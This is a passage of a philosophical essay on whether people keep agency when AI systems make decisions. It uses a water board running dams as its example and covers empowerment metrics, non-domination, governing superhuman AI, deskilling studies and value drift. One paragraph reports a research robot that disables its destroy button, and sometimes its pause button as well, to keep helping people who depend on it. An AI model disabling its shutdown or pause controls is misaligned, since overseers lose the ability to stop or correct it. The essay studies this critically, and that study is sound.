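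Answering for a decision afterwards may also be too late for the people it affects. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something is lost when AI makes certain high-stakes decisions, even if human experts would agree that they are correct. These are decisions that people owe each other because of their roles, such as a judge's sentence. A defendant facing life in prison deserves to have the decision made and communicated by someone who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. If nobody does it, the defendant doesn't get the respect due to a person, and the judge who handed over the decision gives up part of her own agency and dignity.

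The fever doesn't raise this problem, because nobody had to lose anything to prevent it. But the best plan for the valley could also take so much water from one farmer that she loses her farm, and every expert might agree that this was right. A board member doesn't need to understand hydrology to take responsibility for that decision. She has to know that this farm will fail, understand what that means to the woman who runs it, and decide to go ahead anyway. She could do this while taking the forecasts on trust, so people can keep this part of deciding even when they can't evaluate the whole plan.

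The manager ordered the system to do whatever was best, but its decision was not her act, because she didn't know there was a farm to consider. Afterwards she could visit the farmer, explain why she trusted the system and apologise. She would then have answered to the farmer for the decision, but she still couldn't change it.

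## Freedom as open options and as the power to contest

The farmer who lost her farm needed some power over the decision while somebody could still change it. Two conceptions of freedom start from this kind of power. Under the first, people are free to the extent that they have open options, and under the second, they are free if nobody holds power over them that they can't check. Neither requires people to evaluate what an AI system produces, so a water board that can't judge its thirty-year schedule (case B) might still have agency over its dams.

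### Measuring open options

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of open options that they called empowerment. It treats the link between a person's actions and what happens afterwards as a communication channel, and asks how much information her actions could carry through it. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines the measure by what an agent can later sense, while other versions use the later state of the world. If A is the action and S′ is the later state, then

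empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A),

and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing among the available actions. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits. H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the person took. The difference between them, I(A; S′), is the mutual information between actions and later states.

A dam operator with four buttons, each of which reliably opens a different gate, has 2 bits of empowerment. If she presses the buttons equally often, there are four equally likely results, so H(S′) is log₂ 4, or 2. Anyone who knows which button she pressed also knows the result, so H(S′|A) is 0. Her empowerment is lower if the buttons are unreliable. With two buttons that each open the other's gate one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable buttons. *Efficient Empowerment*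 (2015) points out that the measure is zero when every action leads to the same state.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) links this idea to the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness. Seligman argued that people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or no effect, and that being stuck in such situations can harm their mental health.

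*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) reviews several proposals for AI systems that protect or enlarge people's empowerment. In one, Salge and Polani (2017) suggested replacing Asimov's laws of robotics with rules that include keeping a human's empowerment high. A robot following these rules wouldn't need to know what anybody wants. It could move a fallen branch off a path without knowing where the walker was going.

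### Buttons without labels

The operator now has two unlabelled buttons. One always opens the upper gates and the other always opens the lower gates. Her empowerment is 1 bit, because which gates open depends entirely on which button she presses. But if she wants to open the lower gates and may press only once, she will succeed half the time, which is no better than chance. She doesn't control the result, because it doesn't depend on what she wants.

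If she could press a button, look at the gates and press again, she would soon learn to use her one bit. But she would be evaluating results, and she would need them soon enough to correct a mistake. The daily releases in case A let the board's engineers do this, whereas adopting the thirty-year schedule is more like pressing the button only once.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment can leave a person unable to get anything she wants. In one example, she has three moves and might want any of four things. The assistant can block all four and let her play with seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. At each move she can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. The assistant can instead freeze the switches and let her reach her goals. She can then reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none, which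 gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment would therefore give her the useless switches. According to the paper, an AI system drafted its text and carried out its derivations under one author's direction, but this example is small enough to check by hand.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid both problems by counting goals. For each goal that a person might have, the AI system estimates V, the chance that she would reach it if she wanted it, given what she knows and how reliably she acts. Her power in bits is then

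W = log₂ Σ V^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ is a number greater than 1, for which they suggest 2. The table applies this to an operator who might want either pair of gates open and who never presses the wrong button if she knows which is which.

| Situation | V for the upper gates | V for the lower gates | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has two labelled buttons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
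| The system always opens the upper gates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| She has two unlabelled buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 bit |

Unlabelled buttons score worse than having no choice, even though an operator who is equally likely to want either pair of gates gets her way half the time in both situations. The difference comes from ζ, and if ζ were 1 the two would tie. Heitzig and Potham want reliable results to count for more than uncertain ones, which is reasonable because someone who knows that the upper gates will open can at least move her boat.

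A system that maximises this kind of power has a reason to label its buttons and commit to what each one does. It doesn't have to guess which gates the operator wants. In a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase a person's power without telling it where she wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of her way.

More options don't always give people more power on this measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) models a person who sometimes picks the wrong option, and does so more often from a longer menu. For a fairly error-prone person (ζ = 2 and a rationality parameter of 2), the formula gives a sum of squares of 1.55 with two options, from which she picks the one she wants 88 per cent of the time. With six options, she picks it 60 per cent of the time and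 the sum rises to 2.13, which is about the best she can do. With fifty, she picks it only 13 per cent of the time and the sum falls to 0.86, so she would be better off with a single option.

This measure is a clear improvement for the operator, but it relies on a list of goals that people might have and a model of how they behave. If the model wrongly represents the operator as able to read the labels, the system will overestimate her power, and somebody has to be able to notice the mistake. The evidence about how such systems would behave comes from toy models, and Heitzig and Potham ask independent researchers to look for faults.

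### Options over a thirty-year schedule

In case B, empowerment gives little weight to the choice that matters most. Suppose two schedules differ only in that one would handle a two-hundred-year flood safely and the other would not. The choice between them makes an observable difference only if such a flood comes within the thirty years, and the chance of that is about 14 per cent. If we count the size of any flood as part of the later state, the choice is worth only 0.14 bits, while a choice between two paint colours for the control room is worth one bit.

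Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't help the board either. If the members can't tell the two schedules apart, they are in the same position as the operator with unlabelled buttons. The system could label one schedule "safe", but they would have to take the label on trust.

The board can still prefer decisions it can reverse. A schedule it can change every January leaves more options open than one that encourages people to build houses on the old flood plain. If a much better model of the river appears in year eight, a board that has kept its options open can use it. But the members need some way to know when to change the schedule, and they won't learn that from ten uneventful years.

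Giving one person more options can also leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses how an assistant can come to choose actions that raise its user's empowerment while lowering a bystander's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment measurably reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of randomly generated environments. A system that served only upstream farms could easily reduce the options of farms downstream.

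Heitzig and Potham's 2025 proposal limits such trades by giving more weight to people who have little power. With their settings, if one person goes from two certain options to one, no gain to someone who already has two can offset the loss. This protects a farmer's last choice. It doesn't settle case D, where the schedule takes water from farms to preserve wetlands, because both sides may have plenty of options and still disagree about which ones matter.

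### The kindly master

Counting options also leaves out who could take them away. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. The slave can do what he likes and may have more options than many free people. But he has them only because his master allows it. If the master's mood changed, the slave could do nothing about it, so he has to stay on good terms with the master and watch what he says.

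Pettit concludes that this man is not free. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in your life. Someone who has that power dominates you even if they never use it. Interference that you control doesn't dominate you. If farmers vote for a rule against pumping from the river in August and can repeal it, the rule takes an option away from each of them without dominating them.

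A farmer downstream of a dam run by an AI system might get her water every summer and a polite forecast each May, yet have no recourse if the water stopped. Her position would be like that of someone with a kindly master. It is less clear who would be dominating her, because Pettit defines domination as a relation between agents, and some people will deny that an AI system is an agent. But the board could change the system's instructions and the supplier could change the system itself, so she is exposed to somebody's power either way. She needs a way to check that power, such as a court that can suspend the schedule or a vote for the board's members.

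The board needs protection too. If only the supplier can alter the system, the board depends on the supplier's goodwill much as the farmer depends on the board's.

### Rulers whose reasons nobody can follow

Even if the system's schedules are the best available, that alone doesn't justify giving it this power. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to lock his fridge. We need a further argument for letting the system run the dams, such as that the board appointed it, or Raz's claim that an authority helps people comply with reasons they already have.

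In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) applies Estlund's point to a 2016 case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as they received warnings about its limits. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost observes that this division works while judges can form their own view. A board that can't do so may still call the system its adviser, but if it always takes the advice, the system is in effect making the decisions.

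Rost argues more broadly that theories of legitimate government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal cognitive abilities. John Rawls, for example, held that people in power must be able to justify its use with reasons that all citizens can assess. They can't meet this requirement if citizens can't understand the reasons. Pettit's theory makes a similar assumption, because people can contest an arbitrary use of power only if they can recognise it as arbitrary.

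To test this claim, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government. A constitution defines its task, and human institutions can override it and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. The table lists the six dimensions on which Rost assesses this arrangement, each with an existing institution that illustrates it.

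| Dimension | What it requires | Existing example | Difficulty with a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can see what justifies the power | Risk scores in sentencing | Nobody can follow its reasons |
| Accountability | Somebody can inspect its work, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | All three checks weaken together |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators with six-month terms | It must accept limits that it could overcome |
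| Non-domination | People can contest what it does | The European Commission | The gap in ability itself gives it uncontrolled power |
| Subsidiarity | It decides only what lower levels can't | National parliaments' objections to EU proposals | There is always a case for giving it more to do |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system |

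Rost finds structural failures in legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. Better institutions might fix the failures in subsidiarity and resilience. For example, courts could enforce the limits of the system's task, and several systems could check each other. But Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new theory. We don't yet know what would count as justifying a decision to people who could never understand the justification, or what it would mean for them to contest the decisions of a system that will always be far more capable than they are.

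Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools may fix, from incomprehensibility, which means that people couldn't follow a system's reasoning even with full access to it. The argument for new theory depends on incomprehensibility. If future systems can translate their reasons into steps people can follow, much of the problem goes away.

The argument could also be called circular, since it takes its tests from theories of human government and applies them to something that isn't human. Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions, so they aren't rigged. This shows that the tests can tell one institution from another, but not that a far more capable system should have to pass them.

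The theories may presuppose less than parity. Most citizens can't follow a central bank's models, so they rely on economists who can, on legislators who question the bank's governors, and on an inflation rate that anyone can look up. In case B the board has no measure like the inflation rate, and it wouldn't have one even if its engineers were as clever as the system. A schedule written by the best hydrologist in the country would be just as hard to check against floods that haven't happened. So at least part of Rost's problem can arise before anyone builds a superintelligence, wherever results come too late for people to judge a decision by them.

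### A veto that nobody knows how to use

The obvious objection to relying on a power to contest is that a veto is useless if you can't tell when to use it. The board can refuse any schedule, but if its members can't tell good schedules from bad ones, they can only refuse at random. On Pettit's account, controlling a power means both influencing it and giving it a direction, and a random veto gives it no direction.

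One reply is that people can judge the effects of a decision on their own lives. John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the wearer of a shoe is the best judge of whether it pinches and where, although a shoemaker may be the best judge of how to fix it. The farmer can tell that her barley died without understanding hydrology. If she and fifty others complain, the board learns something that may not be in the system's data.

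This works well in case D, where the schedule hurts identifiable people in ways they can describe. It works fairly well in case A, although a farmer with a dry field may not know whether to blame the release or the weather. In case B, complaints would mislead the board, as inspections of ordinary years would. If one summer in five is dry, the board should expect six dry summers in thirty years, but only 0.15 two-hundred-year floods. Complaints about wasted space in the reservoir will therefore arrive roughly forty times as often as complaints about flooding.

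Complaints also need some power to change the decision. Rost describes the procedure by which national parliaments can object to a proposed European law. In 2012, twelve of them objected to a proposal on collective action by workers, and the European Commission withdrew it. But the Commission said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments, and the rules would have let the Commission proceed despite the objections. A farmer whose objections only oblige the board to reconsider is in the same weak position.

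A better reply to the objection is that authority can lapse unless people renew it. With a veto, the system stays in charge when members are too confused or busy to act. If its mandate expires every five years, the system stops unless somebody makes the case for continuing. Roman dictators had to step down after six months at most, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis and resigned after sixteen days. But Rost warns that modern emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies, and a renewal can easily become a formality.

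A five-year term would rarely include a large flood, so at most renewals the members would know little more than they did at the start. But they could attach conditions to the mandate that somebody can check. They might require an outside engineer to rerun the schedule on the newest model of the river, or the supplier to list every change it has made to the system since the last vote. If the conditions are not met, the members can let the mandate lapse without judging the schedule.

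The members may also have reasons to refuse that are unrelated to the schedule's quality. They may want people in the valley to run the valley's dams, even if the result is a little worse. Rost accepts self-government as a reason of this kind, and the members can know that they hold it without knowing any hydrology. A veto used for this reason still gives them agency over who runs the dams, though not over what the schedule would do in a flood.

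### When people can't do without the system

All this assumes the board could manage without the system if it had to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose this ability without any AI system seizing power. Governments and companies now respond to people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, that need weakens, and people's influence may weaken with it until they can't get it back. Each step can look harmless. Rost similarly describes legislatures that vote democratically to hand over one task after another to a system that does each one well, until they have little left to decide.

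Critics doubt that people would gradually lose influence if AI systems did what their users asked. People could then have their own systems warn them of the loss and look after their interests, and they would have time to act because the process is gradual. This objection is serious, but it brings back the problem of evaluation, because people would have to recognise which warnings were right. A water board might also find it hard to act alone, because if it kept a full staff of engineers in case it needed them, it would have to charge more for water than its neighbours.

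A calculation shows how dependence weakens the right to revoke. Let q be the chance that the system is bad, H the harm it will do if it is, and K the harm from managing without it. Revoking does harm K for certain, while carrying on does harm qH on average, so revoking makes sense only if q is greater than K/H. In the first year, the old schedule is still available, and K might be 5 when H is 100. The board should then revoke if it thinks the chance that the system is bad is more than 5 per cent.

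Twenty years later, the engineers who used the old schedule have retired, nobody has practised running the gates by hand, and farmers have planted orchards that need exact releases. If K is now 60, the board should revoke only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the system is bad. In case B it may never have enough evidence for that. If K rises above H, the board shouldn't revoke even when it is certain that the system is bad. Its legal right to revoke hasn't changed, but it needs much better evaluation to use it.

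When people depend on an AI, keeping their options open can also conflict with preserving their power to contest what it does. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. The robot aims to preserve people's power over time. It usually keeps the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. But when people can do very little without it, it disables both. In one calculation, a person can attain the equivalent of 100 goals with the robot's help, and the robot expects her to press each button 1 per cent of the time. It disables both buttons if she could attain only about one goal on her own.

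By the open-options standard this may be right, just as it may be right to put a ventilator's switch where nobody can knock it. By Pettit's standard the robot is acting as a kindly master would, because it takes away the person's power to stop it when she depends on it most, for the sake of her options. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might one day fail or start to act against people, which would give it a reason to keep them from depending on it too much.

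A water board can act on the same assumption without redesigning the system. It can forbid building on land that only the system keeps dry. It can also switch the system off for two weeks each year, in a season when mistakes do little damage, and have its engineers run the dams. If the two weeks go badly, the members will know that K has grown, even though they can't judge the schedule.

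## Keeping one's skills and values one's own

The board's engineers run the dams by themselves for two weeks a year, which shows them whether they still can. The practice matters even if the system never fails. Suppose the system produces excellent schedules for twenty years, but by the end nobody on the board can say what makes a schedule good or remember what the members wanted from the river before the system began describing it to them. The valley would be well run, but the board would hardly be governing itself. Whether a board governs itself is a separate question from how well it runs the river, and a self-governing board might run it badly.

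In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) divide self-government within a field of work into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgements in that field. Authentic value-formation is the ability to form values and preferences about it that are really one's own. A person can lose either ability in one field and keep it in others, so an engineer who can no longer plan a software release may still manage her own life well.

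### Tools that don't show when they fail

Buijsman and colleagues argue that using a tool skilfully means switching between relying on it without thinking and stopping to examine it. People know when to switch by noticing signs of failure. Someone digging with a cracked shovel can see the crack or feel the blade give. A radiologist knows that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient breathes at the wrong moment, and pauses it. AI systems give few such signs. A system usually becomes less reliable when its input differs from its training data, but the user often can't tell that the input is unusual. The system may also report high confidence in a wrong answer.

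On this argument, missing signals make an engineer less competent even if she knows as much hydrology as ever. Competence includes having doubts at the right times. If she feels sure when she should be worried, she can't tell whether her decisions serve her aims, and she will rely on the system too much or too little.

This is close to the evaluation-based account but less demanding. The engineer has to know when to doubt a schedule, which she might learn from a warning light even if she can't judge the schedule itself. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warnings for unusual inputs and for relevant facts that a system has left out. Their example is a program that looks for signs of opioid addiction in people's medicine purchases. It can count painkillers bought for a pet, so a note that a vet prescribed them would give the doctor a reason to disregard the result.

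They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how well such warnings work. A warning about unusual inflows could be useful for today's release (case A). For the thirty-year schedule (case B), the members already know that a two-hundred-year flood would be unlike almost everything in the data, so a correct warning wouldn't help them decide whether to adopt the schedule.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

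The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. As part of a trial, the clinics used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

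Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less motivated and less focused without it.

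However, the two periods differed in other ways. After Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out nearly twice as many examinations as before. The patients also differed, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

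Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the original 28.4 per cent, which makes the result harder to interpret. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The AI may have only partly made up for the skill the doctors had lost. Or busier clinics and different patients may have lowered the rates both with and without the AI, in which case the doctors may have lost less skill than it seems.

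*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence of skill loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

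| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, but their trial doesn't rule out a lasting one. I estimate from its margin of error that the experienced doctors' true rate afterwards could have been anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent. The lower end would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish doctors'.

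Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, including Buijsman, offer a more hopeful reading in a 2025 letter with the same title as the Polish study. They suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish study didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, so this is only a possibility. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

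The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, which the water board might arrange for its engineers. But if they practise only in a season when mistakes do little damage, they mostly keep the skills that season requires. To stay ready for a flood, they would also need to practise in a simulator, as pilots do for an engine fire.

### Learning from a stronger system

People can also gain skills from AI. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. The concepts seemed to go beyond what chess players knew. Four top grandmasters studied positions chosen to illustrate them and got better at solving such positions.

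This is encouraging because a grandmaster who has learned a concept can use it without the machine. The study was small, though, and its participants were exceptionally good at learning chess. It shows that they could learn some of what AlphaZero had learned, but we can't infer that they could learn all of it, or that an ordinary club player could do the same.

Other learners have done less well. Buijsman and colleagues describe a study in which students reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI tool. Their suggestions were specific and relevant, but when the researchers took the tool away, their comments became shorter and more generic. Much of the difference may be because the students used AI to produce better comments, while the grandmasters used it to learn. A water board that uses its system only to produce schedules probably won't improve its engineers' skills.

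It could also ask for lessons. The system might teach the engineers that the river rises unusually fast when rain falls on frozen ground, and they could check this against the gauges. They would then understand case A better. In case B, what they learned from simulated floods would be only as good as the simulation.

### Which skills self-government needs

Calculators have made most people worse at mental arithmetic, but this hasn't stopped them from running their own lives. Buijsman and colleagues think the loss is rarely a problem because people learn arithmetic before they depend on calculators. They add that calculators are far more reliable than AI systems and that serious calculator failures are easier to spot. They also accept that a programmer may reasonably lose some ability to write code alone if she can produce better code with AI.

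Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. For example, a sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has lost a skill without losing power over her life.

We can apply this by asking what a person would need to be able to do if the tool went wrong. A shopper charged £340 for a bag of vegetables needs to notice that the price is absurd, but she doesn't need to do long division. Likewise, the board's engineers need to know roughly how much water the channel through the town can carry, what a clogged gauge looks like and how to open the gates by hand, but they don't need to calculate a thirty-year schedule on paper.

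Unfortunately, people may learn the skills they still need by doing work that AI now does for them. An engineer probably learns what a clogged gauge looks like by reading gauges every day, which the system now does for her. New engineers who have never done this daily work may lack the knowledge that made it safe for their predecessors to stop doing it.

The board members need a different skill, which is to recognise what is at stake in a schedule and work out together what they want. A machine can do their arithmetic without changing the answer. But if it also determines how much a farm matters to them, the decision is no longer theirs, even if the answer is good.

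### Values that change without anyone noticing

Case D, where the schedule takes water from farms to preserve wetlands, shows how this could happen. Suppose that for ten years the system's summaries have listed crop losses on the first page, in pounds, and bird counts at the back. The member who has spent thirty years counting birds used to think that keeping the marsh wet was worth a fifth of the farms' water. She now thinks it is worth a tenth and votes sincerely on that view, though nobody has lied to her.

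On Frankfurt's 1971 account, whether the birdwatcher's new priorities are her own depends on what she thinks of them. Unlike the woman who went out for cigarettes, she is content with them and says that she has become more realistic. She wants them to guide her vote, so by this standard they are her own. But the influence that changed her priorities may also have changed her opinion of them. Critics of Frankfurt often press this point by imagining a manipulator who implants both a desire and a wish to act on it. Asking the birdwatcher whether she endorses her endorsement wouldn't help, because a manipulator could have implanted that too.

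John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) therefore looks at how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may have prevented her from reflecting. The birdwatcher would not object to having changed her mind because she learned that the same birds nest safely along the coast. She probably would object if she found out that the order of the pages had changed it.

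Under this test, a person's values can be her own even if others influenced them. The member who grew up on a farm got many of her values from her parents, and they are still hers if she can look at that history without objecting to it. Buijsman and colleagues adopt part of this idea as a minimum condition. A person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the shift fits who she is.

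There is some evidence that people fail to notice when AI influences their views. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30 per cent when it contradicted it. In another experiment, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI system kept making the same kind of errors without it. Neither experiment shows that people's deeper values change over years of use. Buijsman and colleagues present that as a hypothesis, and an opinion about social media is easier to change than a lifelong value.

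Gradual change is harder to see than sudden change. If the weight that the members give to the marsh falls by 3 per cent a year, they won't notice much at any one annual meeting, but after twenty years it will be about 54 per cent of what it was. To detect such a drift, they could write down now how they would divide the water in ten imaginary summers, seal the answers, and decide the same cases again in five years without looking at the first answers. A large difference wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong, since people often change their minds for good reasons, but the members would know to ask what their reasons were.

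They might then ask the system, which holds the records of every meeting and could tell the birdwatcher a plausible story about how her views had matured. If it has also influenced which stories she finds plausible, she may pass Christman's test because of the very influence the test should detect. Christman could rightly say that her reflection was not really free, but she might be unable to tell. In case B, a flood would eventually reveal a bad schedule, but it is hard to think of an event that would reveal to her that her values were no longer her own.

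She would do better to talk to somebody who hasn't been reading the summaries. Her husband may remember what she used to say about the marsh, and so may an old colleague who left the board before the system arrived. Talking to them protects her less if everybody in the valley relies on the same system, because their values may all have shifted in the same direction.

### Taking a system's word for what is right

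The system could also influence the members openly. Suppose it tells them that the marsh ought to have the water, and they agree because it has been right about so much else. They know where their opinion came from. This is moral deference, and philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with it.

In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor believes a friend she has good reason to trust, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor might know from this that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, the ability to grasp why something is right or wrong, explain it in her own words and work out what follows in similar cases. Hills thinks this understanding matters for being a good person, doing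 the right thing for the right reasons and justifying one's actions to others.

Members who defer to the system about the marsh would be in Eleanor's position. If a farmer asked why she must lose a fifth of her water, they could only repeat the system's verdict. If half the marsh silted up three years later, they wouldn't know whether the reasons for saving it still applied.

Paulina Sliwa replied to this kind of argument in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012), arguing that relying on other people's word is no more problematic in ethics than elsewhere. We often ask friends for moral advice, and doing so is often responsible. The member who grew up on a farm may know that she can't think fairly about farmers, so she may do better to trust a colleague she knows to be fair. We are rightly disturbed if somebody has to ask whether cruelty is wrong, but we can explain this by her not already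 knowing the answer, without blaming her for asking.

Sliwa seems right that deferring can be the best a person can do on a given day. The member who defers to her colleague still governs herself, because she has judged her own bias correctly and acted on that judgement. But it would be worrying if she deferred every year and never tried to understand. Hills's argument also applies more strongly to a water board than to Eleanor, because the board uses public power to take something from people, and they can reasonably expect to be given reasons.

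### Advisers that apply one's values, and advisers that question them

Some philosophers have tried to design AI advisers that would avoid this problem. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, in "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018), start from an ideal observer, who is impartial, calm and consistent and knows all the relevant facts. Their adviser would resemble this observer but would work from the user's own principles and values. A member might tell it that people's livelihoods come before wildlife unless a species is endangered. It would then tell her which schedule fits that principle, and perhaps point out that she had voted against it last year. Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this would increase her moral autonomy, because bias or ignorance often keeps people from living up to their own values.

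This could help someone who already knows what she values. But a member may find out what she cares about only by looking at particular cases, as the head of the research group with the AI secretary did. If the adviser applied the member's stated principle for her, she might never discover that she doesn't believe it.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers, in "Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement" (2020), object that such an adviser leaves people too passive once they have stated their values. Their alternative is a conversation in which the assistant asks the member what she means by "livelihood", checks whether her conclusion follows from her reasons, supplies facts and reminds her of the limits of her own judgement, then leaves the decision to her. Philipp Koralus argues for a similar approach in "The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents" (2025). He thinks people without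 help may be overwhelmed by complex decisions, but help that steers their choices reduces their autonomy. AI systems that support open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did, might avoid both problems.

This is the most attractive proposal for case D, because a member who reaches her view in such a conversation can explain it to the farmer. It is not fully neutral, though, because an assistant that asks "What would the orchard owners lose?" will probably leave her with a different view from one that asks "Where would the herons go?" Socrates often led people to conclusions he seemed to have expected. The members could reduce this risk by having each side write questions that the assistant must put to the other, but somebody would still have to notice if it asked them half-heartedly.

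### If an AI system knew moral facts better than people do

If there are facts about how much a marsh matters compared with a harvest, whatever anybody thinks, then a very capable system might know more about ethics than the members do, just as it might know more about floods. This would considerably strengthen the case for deference. A member who insisted on her own judgement would do wrong more often, and her mistakes would harm farmers or birds. The fact that the mistakes were her own would hardly justify that harm.

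But the members would need some reason to think that the system knew better, and ethics has nothing like the gauges in case A. They could check its verdicts on cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to flood a village for fun, but good verdicts there would be little evidence of good judgment where thoughtful people disagree. If the system showed them a consideration they had missed, and they could see why it mattered, they would gain the understanding that Hills values and wouldn't need to defer. They would have to choose between trusting the system and trusting themselves only if they couldn't understand its reasons. Even a system that knew every moral fact might tell them to decide for themselves, since one of those facts might be that the people of a valley are entitled to choose how to share their river.

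Alternatively, what is right for the valley may depend on what its people value, perhaps after careful reflection. A system could still know what is right better than they do, by predicting what they would conclude if they thought for long enough. Similarly, a friend can know that you will hate a job you are about to accept.

On this view, however, changing people's values can change the right answer. If a system called the marsh nearly worthless and then persuaded everyone to agree, its verdict would become correct. If there were independent moral facts, persuasion could not make a false verdict true. So people who doubt that such facts exist have an especially strong reason to worry about unnoticed influence on their values. They can require the system to predict what they would have concluded without its influence, but after twenty years of summaries, that may be very hard for anyone to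 determine.

### Measuring the effects on users

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tried to measure how far AI assistants support people's agency, which they define as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through one's actions. They tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, using 500 simulated user messages for each kind. Another model, o3, graded each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault. The table gives the average scores.

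| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Helping a user act on an unusual value, such as caring more about palindromes than money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a factual error the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a choice such as quitting a job to the user | 39.2% |
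| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or personal adviser | 33.0% |

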